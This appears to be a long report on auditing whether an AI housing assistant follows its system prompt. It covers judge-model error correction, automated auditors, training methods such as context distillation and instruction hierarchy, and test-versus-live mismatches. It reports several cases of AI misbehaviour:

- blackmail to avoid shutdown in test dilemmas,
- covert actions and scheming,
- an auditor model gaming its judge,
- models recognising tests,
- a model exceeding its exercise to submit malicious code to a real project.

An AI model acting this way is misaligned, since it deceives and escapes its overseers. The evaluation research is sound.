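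The 15-model study measured how often models followed a hint about a preference without acknowledging it, and compared the rates for hints from the user and hints from a tool. Changing the system prompt narrowed the gap between these rates on four models and widened it on one, judging by intervals that excluded zero. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result across 15 models, so some of the five effects are probably real, but any one of them could still be a false alarm.

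### When a judge model does the scoring

People could read the answers to 400 questions, but 2,740 questions in two conditions produce 5,480 answers, so an auditor will probably use a judge model for most of them. The judge model's mistakes will change both the measured compliance rate and the measured prompt effect.

Suppose the judge passes 98% of compliant answers and wrongly passes 20% of non-compliant ones. The rate it reports is:

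reported rate = 0.98 × true rate + 0.20 × (1 − true rate)

| Service | True rates, on / off | Reported rates, on / off | True effect | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% / 61% | 94.9% / 67.6% | 35 points | 27.3 points |
| B | 96% / 95% | 94.9% / 94.1% | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| C | 70% / 35% | 74.6% / 47.3% | 35 points | 27.3 points |
| D | 40% / 40% | 51.2% / 51.2% | 0 points | 0 points |

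The judge's errors put the measured compliance rates of A and B below the required 95%, although both meet it. The errors raise the measured rates of C and D, which produce many bad answers that the judge can pass by mistake. Every prompt effect shrinks to 78% of its true size, because the judge passes 98% of good answers and 20% of bad ones (0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78).

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the correction is simple:

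corrected rate = (reported rate − 0.20) / 0.78

Epidemiologists developed this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. Dividing by 0.78 also magnifies the random error. With 400 questions, Service A's prompt effect is again 35 points after correction, but the interval is now about 28 to 42 points. The interval for its compliance rate is about 93% to 99%.

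Those intervals still assume that the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly. The auditor has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also scored. If the judge passes 10 of 50 bad answers, its true rate of wrongly passing them could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. To find 50 bad answers, people would have to read about 1,250 answers from the on condition, where the service complies 96% of the time, but only about 130 from the off condition.

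*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include uncertainty about a judge's error rates when calculating an interval. Its judge decided whether items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used it on 65,704 pairs. To calculate each interval, they repeatedly resampled the scientific papers under review and varied the judge's error rates, since 164 pairs were too few to estimate those rates precisely. The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the larger set.

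An on-off comparison can easily break the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. Suppose Service D's prompt makes the assistant sound cautious without making it admit more conflicts. True compliance stays at 40%, and the judge passes 98% of compliant answers in both conditions. But it passes 60% of noncompliant answers with the prompt on, because they contain phrases such as "guidance may vary", and only 20% with it off. The reported compliance rates are then 75.2% and 51.2%, so a prompt with no effect on compliance appears to add 24 points. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates from the off condition raises the apparent effect to about 31 points.

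*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, and every value in the 95% interval had Gemma behind.

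Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from the human scores for each model and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead, though by 14.9 points rather than 4.8. The judge was so poor at assessing Gemma's answers that no method worked well. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ between models. The housing auditor should do the same for the two conditions, which requires people to score a random sample of answers from each.

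### Judges that read agents' logs

If the housing assistant could also fill in forms or contact the council, the auditor would have to check what it did as well as what it said. The evidence would be a log of messages and actions, and several studies from 2026 found that judge models make serious mistakes when assessing such logs.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used a judge for four of the rules in a simulated flight-booking service. One rule, for example, required the assistant to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers scored 208 cases themselves and disagreed about only one. On the other 207, the judge agreed with them 39.6% of the time:

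| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while people flagged only 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations but also flagged 73% of the compliant cases. Because these rates are so close, a correction formula would magnify any random error almost sixfold. The judge had given the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the researchers repeated its calls, which shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

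The quality check that Zhang and colleagues studied, on a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders, had the opposite problem. The judge model had often detected problems like the 23 that the check missed. In a set of 220 conversations, its notes described 114 defects in confirming orders or tracking the customer's cart. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use these scores. No formula can correct a reported defect rate of zero in such a case, because the check would report zero however many defects there were.

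Judges are also less accurate when they must connect events that are far apart in a log. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, asked models whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models tested handled this simple rule well but had similar trouble with more complex ones. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules increased.

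Alamdari and colleagues got better results by having a language model label what happened at each step and a program then apply the rule using formal logic. With this method, even small models matched or outperformed large ones that judged the whole log by themselves. The logs came from simulated tasks such as cooking and deliveries, and the judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer among the strongest models. But the method would still suit a rule such as "never submit a form before telling the user about a conflict", because the auditor could check each label separately.

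Nagarajan and colleagues had one model write a factual summary of each log without knowing which rules an auditor might later check, then had another model apply each rule to the summary. They measured accuracy as the chance that a log with a violation would get a higher suspicion score than a log without one, so guessing would score 0.5. On rules that combine several facts, a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights scored 0.706 when it read the full logs and 0.777 when it read the summaries. A version with 31 billion weights scored 0.713 on the full logs. Even with the best of these scores, people would still have to find many violations themselves, and the summaries sometimes omitted details from long outputs.

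### Auditors that write their own questions

Unlike judge models, automated auditors also choose what to ask. They are good at finding failures, but the share of conversations they flag is not a compliance rate.

In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) built an auditor that tests whether a chatbot follows a user's custom instructions. It gives the target model the instruction as a system prompt, holds several conversations with it and flags answers that seem to break the instruction. In a pilot study, GPT-5 Mini audited GPT-5 Chat on 65 instructions that people had shared on Reddit and flagged at least one problem for 84.6% of them.

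Two experts then reviewed the flagged conversations. Both found a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.38), so some of the uncertainty came from the instructions or the scoring rule, not from the auditor. The auditor also provoked some violations. For example, it asked a chatbot that had been instructed to use Australian spelling to reproduce American spellings exactly, and the chatbot complied. Clark and colleagues recommend making the auditor less adversarial.

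*PROBE* trains a small model, the auditor, to find failures that an ordinary customer could encounter. The auditor talks to the flight-booking assistant and receives rewards for exposing violations of different rules while behaving like a plausible customer. It sees only the conversation, while checking software reads the full log. Across 50 test conversations, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the service's 20 rules.

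Because of the judge's errors, Mishra and colleagues scored the results again using only fixed checks written in code. Training had partly taught one version of the auditor to exploit the judge. During its training, the number of bookings that the judge said the assistant had changed without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and the fixed check confirmed none of them. With the judge removed, the best trained auditor's total fell from 12 rules to 11:

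| Method | Rules with at least one violation found |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 5% |
| Larger model without training | 35% |
| Larger model with examples | 45% |
| Best trained small model | 55% |
| Fixed script written with advance knowledge of what triggers each violation | 55% |
| Larger model acting as a cooperative customer | 60% |

The cooperative customer did best because it completed bookings, which tested a rule that the trained auditor hadn't reached. Over 90% of the assistant's actions in conversations with the trained auditors were flight searches, so the rules about making and changing bookings rarely applied. If an auditor finds no violation of such a rule, the assistant may never have had the chance to break it.

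The trained auditor also found violations of 8 of the 20 rules when tested on a model not used in its training. On another customer-service test, the auditor found violations of 2 of the 10 rules before training and 3 after.

These percentages count rules that the assistant broke at least once, so one failure in 50 conversations counts as much as 50. To estimate how often the housing assistant hides a conflict, the auditor needs questions selected without regard to how the assistant answered them. An automated auditor can reveal the kinds of question that lead to failures, such as a user demanding a quick yes or no. The auditor should then write new questions of that kind and ask them in both conditions. Reusing the answers that the automated auditor flagged would bias the comparison. Every one of them is a failure with the prompt on, so the compliance rate in that condition would be zero,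 and even the best system prompt would appear useless or harmful.

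## How post-training changes the result

Every rate in the housing test so far describes one version of the model. Suppose the vendor has kept two checkpoints, one from before it trained the model on the agency's rule and one from after. It asks both the same questions with the system prompt on and off, and gets these invented rates:

| Checkpoint | On condition | Off condition | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
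| Before policy training | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| After policy training | 96% | 95% | 1 point |

Compliance with the prompt on rose by 16 points, but the prompt effect almost disappeared. The interaction formula used earlier for the output filter also works here, with training in place of the filter:

interaction = (on − off, after training) − (on − off, before training)

= (96 − 95) − (80 − 30) = −49 points

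Training added 16 percentage points with the prompt on and 65 with it off, which gives the same difference of −49 points. With 400 independent questions per rate, the 95% interval is about −56 to −42 points.

Some of this fall was inevitable, because an instruction can add at most 5 percentage points to a service that already complies 95% of the time. But the instruction also prevented a smaller share of the failures that would occur without it. If it caused no new failures, that share fell from 71% before training to 20% afterwards.

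An auditor who tests only the final model gets the same figures as for Service B. They might infer that the instruction never worked, or that the vendor wrote it for show, although it added 50 points on the earlier checkpoint. They might also tell the vendor that the instruction is safe to delete, although deleting it could lower the result by 50 points if the vendor later switches to a model without the same training.

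The four rates also don't show how much of the final 96% compliance is due to the prompt and how much to training. Compliance with both is 66 points higher than with neither. If the prompt is counted first, it accounts for 50 of those points and training for 16. If training is counted first, it accounts for 65 and the prompt for 1. Both calculations are correct, and the rates give no reason to prefer either.

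### Training on the policy itself

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to move a policy out of the prompt, since the service otherwise has to process it again with every question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that the policies in commercial system prompts run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical user's question has 50 to 200. If the model learns the policy in training, the company can leave it out of the prompt.

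Safety training provided an early example of this. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching its reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI later used the method with rules against scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that after this training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests.

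Wang, Liu and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Illinois trained a model to follow complicated business rules without having them in its prompt. The model first learns to predict the text of the policy along with worked examples. It then learns to imitate examples that reason through the rules, and finally learns by trial and error, with the policy in the prompt for some attempts and absent for others. After training, the model scored up to 79 percentage points higher without the policy than the original model had with it. The gains were large because the original model followed the policy poorly even when it was in the prompt, scoring 13% on the hardest text-only version of one test.

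If a model has been trained to follow a policy, an auditor may find no instruction to remove from the system prompt. A prompt can also refer to a policy without stating it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained models to associate each policy document with a short identifying code, which made prompts up to 97.3% shorter. Deleting the code could sharply reduce compliance, even though a reader could not tell from the prompt what the policy required.

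Simple rules are probably easier to train into a model's weights than complicated ones. When Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked examples alone, its performance fell by up to 46% as the policy's nested if-then rules went from one level deep to three. The housing assistant might therefore learn to report disagreements between pages but still need the written policy for an exception, such as how to treat a page that applies only in Wales. The auditor should measure the prompt effect separately for the rule and its exceptions.

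### Copying the prompted model

Context distillation trains a model without a prompt to answer as a model with the prompt would. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. It works like this:

1. A "teacher" model receives the system prompt and a question. A "student" model, which may start as an identical copy, receives only the question.
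2. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answer. In the on-policy form, the student writes it.
3. At each word, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to the possible next words.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise this quantity for a question x, a system prompt c and the answer so far, y:

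loss = average over words of KL[student(next word | x, y) ‖ teacher(next word | c, x, y)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. If the loss fell to zero, the student would behave without the prompt exactly as the teacher does with it, so the off rate after training would equal the teacher's on rate. In the checkpoint example, copying the earlier model perfectly would raise the off rate from 30% to 80%. Reaching 95% would require another step, such as discarding the teacher's bad answers before training.

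Ye and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested the method with system prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying hateful or offensive text. These are the accuracy rates with on-policy training:

| Task | Model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Safety | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
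| Safety | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Medical | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical | Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |

Every distilled model scored higher without the prompt than the original model had with it. Training on similar questions may explain some of the gain, since the training and test questions came from the same collections. The table doesn't show how the distilled models score with the prompt restored, so the prompt's effect after training is unknown, but the scores do set an upper limit on how much it could add. For the smallest Llama model on the safety task, the prompt added 39 points before distillation and could add at most 17 afterwards.

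Developers use context distillation on their main products. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of how it made its training examples. OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, had the model generate answers, and then removed the system prompts from the data. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) classifies this method as context distillation.

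Anthropic used a similar method in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) to try to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated responses to similar dilemmas with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They then deleted those instructions before training Claude on the responses. The best version reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 3%.

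In a service trained this way, the instruction that shaped the behaviour is in neither the live system prompt nor the finished training examples, so an auditor would have to ask how the developer generated the examples.

### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Training can also increase a system prompt's effect on a model. A model reads the operator's instructions and the user's messages as one long text, and without training it doesn't reliably prioritize one over the other. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced training in an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, that version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and ranked only three sources of instructions.

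OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks four sources of instructions, with the system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user and the output of tools. In its example, a developer has told a maths tutor to help without giving away the answer, but the user asks for the answer anyway. One model supplies it, while a model that follows the ranking suggests a first step instead.

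Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the paper behind that account, define the ranking exactly. Start with B, the set of all possible answers, and take the sources from highest rank to lowest. If C is the set of answers that the next source allows, then:

new B = the answers in both B and C, if there are any; otherwise B stays as it was

In the housing service, the operator's line requires the model to acknowledge a conflict between pages. If a user writes "Just yes or no", a one-word answer can't do that, so the model should ignore the user's demand. If the user asks for one sentence instead, the model can follow both instructions and should.

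Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow higher-ranking instructions when lower-ranking ones conflict with them. They gave it simple high-ranking instructions, such as to write only in a certain data format. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5 Mini break them, and revised the messages after each failed attempt. A short program checked the answers, so the training didn't depend on a judge model. Training raised the average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

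The improvement depended on which sources of instructions conflicted. On one internal test, the model's score for following the developer over the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score for following the system message over the developer stayed at 0.86. For a vendor like the one in the housing example, such training should help the model keep following the operator's line when users push against it. It might not help when that line conflicts with the model developer's own instructions.

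*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's goal from the constraints on how to carry it out, and reports that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no cases in which two goals conflict. Adding such cases made two smaller models better at following the instruction ranking on tasks they hadn't trained on. A user of a housing service might create this kind of conflict by asking for a poem when the operator has instructed the model to explain official guidance.

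A small prompt effect can therefore mean that the model never learned to prioritize the operator's text. Compliance would then be low whether the prompt is on or off, as with Service D.

### Training under one prompt

Developers often train a model with a particular prompt in place, and what the model learns may then depend on that prompt. *P^2O* (2026), which presents a method for training models on hard problems with added hints, explains that training with the hints improves performance when they are present but doesn't explicitly transfer that improvement to questions without them. In an extreme case, performance was close to random when Wang, Liu and colleagues trained with the policy in the prompt and then removed it.

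If post-training has mainly taught a model to treat the particular text of a system prompt as a cue, switching that prompt off and on would show a very large effect. An auditor might wrongly attribute this effect to the clarity of the instruction. Rewording the instruction would help to tell the two explanations apart, since a model that follows its meaning should also follow a paraphrase.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this dependence to keep unwanted habits out of a model's normal behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained normally, the model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so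 training changed the model's general behaviour less.

They applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour once the prompt was removed. That misbehaviour now depended largely on the prompt, but the models still wrote insecure code without it. Training with a placebo prompt of similar form that didn't mention the code's errors did not reduce the wider misbehaviour.

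The suppressed behaviour can return under a different prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With no system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With a system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python code, the figure was 25%. An on-off comparison would have shown the difference, but an auditor who tested only without a system prompt would have passed the model.

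Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts bring misaligned behaviour back. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. That prompt openly asks for bad conduct, but Tan and colleagues had found that some harmless prompts, including "You write secure code", also bring the behaviour back.

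Across prompts, the similarity of a prompt's text to the training prompt only partly predicted the rate of misaligned answers (correlation 0.67). The similarity of the model's internal signals predicted it better (0.89). In a second experiment, on capital letters, text similarity failed as a predictor (−0.24), while internal similarity still worked (0.90). These correlations come from one family of models, and measuring internal similarity requires access to the weights, so an auditor without them has to try a variety of prompts.

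Training under a prompt can also have the opposite result, as when mentions of goblins spread to ChatGPT responses written without OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Judging by their shares of ChatGPT's traffic, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Mentions rose almost in proportion with and without the prompt, so that ratio would have barely changed. An auditor who tracked only the ratio would have missed the spread, but one who tracked the rate with the prompt off would have seen it.

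OpenAI suspects that the habit of mentioning goblins spread through reused data. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and developers can use a model's answers as examples in later training, where the model learns the habit again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Gizmodo's "The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us" reports that the instruction suppressing the habit in Codex appeared twice and allowed mentions of such creatures only when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

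The Spanish stayed tied to its prompt and the goblins didn't, possibly because the Spanish prompt described the habit, while the Nerdy prompt was an instruction to be playful that didn't mention goblins. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt had to describe a behaviour to contain it. The training methods also differed. Tan and colleagues had the model imitate examples, while OpenAI used rewards and may have reused the answers. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an auditor can't assume that a behaviour trained under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

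### Crossing training with prompting

The same final compliance rate can come with almost any prompt effect. Suppose four versions of the housing assistant all start at 80% with the prompt and 30% without it, and all reach 96% with the prompt after different training:

| Training | On | Off | Prompt effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the policy, or by context distillation | 96% | 95% | 1 point | −49 points |
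| Under the prompt, with the behaviour spreading beyond it | 96% | 70% | 26 points | −24 points |
| In the priority of instructions | 96% | 35% | 61 points | +11 points |
| Under the prompt, with the behaviour tied to it | 96% | 30% | 66 points | +16 points |

These rates are invented, and few published experiments report all four rates needed to calculate an interaction. The experiment described earlier, run by a student on a Harvard course in AI safety, varied both training and prompts. A lightly trained DeepSeek model with a suitable prompt refused toxic requests almost as often as a safety-trained model.

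The student wrote three system prompts: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless; a list of eight principles; and thirty lines of detailed rules. The student ran both models with each prompt alone, with every combination of prompts, and with no prompt, which made 16 versions. Each version answered 500 questions three times.

Each of the prompts greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of toxic requests. On harmless requests, the prompts made much less difference to the safety-trained model. With every prompt, it refused 98% to 100% of the harmless requests that sounded most suspicious. This suggests that these prompts couldn't undo that model's training, but an auditor who tested only that model might go too far and conclude that no system prompt can reduce unnecessary refusals.

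The effect of a prompt also varied between models with different training. The shortest prompt noticeably increased unnecessary refusals in the DeepSeek model but not in GPT-4o. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two main models differed in more than their safety training: one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Results also varied a good deal from run to run, and the student did no significance tests.

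*IH-Challenge* comes closer to isolating the effect of training, since it compares GPT-5 Mini before and after. Guo and colleagues added reminders to both versions, for example by stating the ranking of instructions in the system prompt or repeating the operator's instruction after the user's message. Most of these reminders helped the original model but lost their effect after training, and a few made the trained model less reliable.

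The same training made a safety policy in the system prompt work better and a reminder about rank work worse. This may be because a model that has learned the ranking gains little from reading it again, but still needs to be told what the policy is. The auditor should therefore not conclude that the prompt always matters less after training, but ask whether training covered the content of the particular instruction.

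Fixed test questions can also understate the value of an output monitor, a second model that checks for disobedience. The monitor added little to the trained model's scores on the standard tests. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, revising their messages as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model and 7.1% against the trained model with the monitor.

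### Inspecting the training instead

Suppose the auditor of the housing assistant finds a prompt effect of one point and asks the vendor why. The explanation might be in the training records, which could include thousands of examples in which the model reports a conflict between official pages, or show that the vendor generated its examples with the operator's line in place. A well-trained model would then be expected to show a small effect.

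Records showing that a model was trained on good examples don't establish that it behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like those in the test, and in every transcript the assistant resisted the temptation. A reviewer would have approved of the data, but training on it reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

Better examples of the same kind brought the rate down much further, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

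The training data that generalised best consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. An inspector who searched the training records for examples that matched the rule would have given more weight to the less effective data.

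Inspecting only the last stage of training can also miss what shaped a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a set of principles, then fine-tuned them to behave accordingly. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described. If a vendor fine-tunes somebody else's model, those documents may belong to another company.

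The closest equivalent of a prompt ablation is to retrain the model with one component removed. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on the advice conversations without first having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. This is strong evidence that the rewriting mattered, but only someone who can retrain the model can obtain it.

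The available methods differ greatly in cost:

| Inspection | Access and cost | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, prompt on and off | Control of the prompt; 4,000 answers for 400 questions asked five times in each condition | Compliance in the test and the current prompt effect | Why the effect is large or small |
| Earlier checkpoints, prompt on and off | Saved weights and computers to run them; another 4,000 answers for each checkpoint | When the behaviour became independent of the prompt | Which part of training was responsible |
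| Training examples, and the prompts that generated them | The developer's confidential data; many hours of reading | What the developer tried to teach | Whether the model learned it |
| Reward rules and scored answers | The developer's records and staff who can analyse them | Incentives the developer didn't intend, such as the reward for goblins | How the model behaves outside training |
| Retraining with one part left out | The whole training process; at least one new training run | Whether that part of training caused the behaviour | Whether the live service complies |

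The 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's experiment contained about 30 million tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 1,500 hours to read them. A judge model could read them instead, but it would need to be checked too.

If the final model shows a prompt effect close to zero and the agency needs to know why, one earlier checkpoint is probably the best thing to buy next. The agency can test it with the same questions and scoring rule to see whether the instruction once had an effect, without reading the training data. The agency would need to ask for the checkpoint in the contract, since a vendor that rents its model from a developer may not have one to offer.

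## When a favourable result does not describe the live service

The housing assistant could score 96% in a carefully run test and still hide conflicts from many of its users. The vendor may serve a different configuration from the one it tested, the service or the model may behave differently during testing, or the vendor may have changed the service since the test.

### The tested version and the served version

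Buyers can rarely confirm that a published evaluation describes the service on offer. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, which run other companies' models. To connect an evaluation to a service, a reader needs to know exactly which version the developer evaluated, which version the service runs now, and which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies published all of this. The paper also describes four small tests of live services. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the host, the language and the date, and outsiders could not tell why without a documented link to a particular version.

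In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) searched specifically for counterexamples but found the same gap at nine developers. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI's API offers versions identified by date, and the report doesn't match those names to the dated versions. A developer can also keep the same name when it changes the model. DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

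Two copies of the same model can differ too. Most widely used models are quantised, which means their weights are stored with less numerical precision so that the models run on cheaper hardware. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, compressed several openly available models and changed nothing else. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, accepted harmless ones and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But when Ferrara asked them open questions, such as how to deal with tenants who are behind on rent, about 24% to 27% of their answers contained unprompted stereotypes, as rated by a judge model. This happened in all eight languages tested.

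These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of compression. The rate hardly changed with the degree of compression, and Ferrara is unsure whether more compression means more bias. The article gives no separate rate for the uncompressed models, so it doesn't show how much of the problem compression caused. It does show that a model can pass the usual short checks while about a quarter of its longer answers contain a fault.

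For the housing assistant, suppose the vendor tests the full model, which complies in 96% of cases, but sends 30% of live questions to a compressed copy that complies in 85%. The live rate is:

0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 85% = 92.7%

The service misses the required 95%, although the test result was accurate for the copy that the vendor tested.

When there is such a mismatch, the live service and the test copy usually give consistently different answers to the same questions, which the shuffling test described earlier can detect. To prevent a mismatch, the vendor can record with every answer the model version and its precision, the host, and the versions of the system prompt, filters and page index. A label alone may not be enough, since Ferrara found that labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents,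 which Abraham and Bucknall call the strongest such method in their sample. Attestation could also tie the prompt to the answer.

An auditor may also need permission to test the live service. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict outside benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency, but its terms prohibit benchmarking. The agency's contract should therefore secure a right to test the live service, including any permission the vendor needs from the model's developer.

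### A prompt written for its readers

People can be reassured by reading a system prompt even when another layer of the service determines the answers. Suppose the housing prompt contains the line about conflicting pages, and the auditor tests it on a copy of the service that always supplies both pages. The line works well in that test, but the live service's search component returns only the newest page, so the model never receives the conflicting pages together. The vendor might have set up the search this way to save money, with no intention to mislead.

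The same mismatch can be deliberate. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance with a published rulebook could lead developers to make its rules vague or leave out the difficult ones. A published rulebook is also unlikely to reveal objectionable behaviour, such as a secret loyalty. Providers have the same incentives when they write a system prompt they expect a regulator to read. Training can also counteract the prompt's instructions (see the previous section).

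A favourable result may not describe the live service if the live answers don't follow the system prompt, or if rewriting an important line of the prompt makes no difference in a complete copy of the service. A prompt supplied in good faith can produce the same signs if the model doesn't follow it, so the auditor can't infer bad faith from them alone. The auditor can address the problem by testing the complete service and asking for every instruction, search rule and filter that affects the answer.

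### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave better because the conversation looks like a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

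In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common such behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer Claude models may be better behaved, but they also recognised the purpose of the exercise much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a behaviour test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

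Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse than its behaviour in real use, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. The original incident is also limited as evidence about ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran without the cyber safeguards that the company deploys with its general-release models.

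One part of the investigation closely resembles an on-off comparison. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack. This had a very large effect, but the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%). Because the model's statements often didn't match its actions, the housing auditor also has a reason not to rely on asking the assistant whether it would report a conflict.

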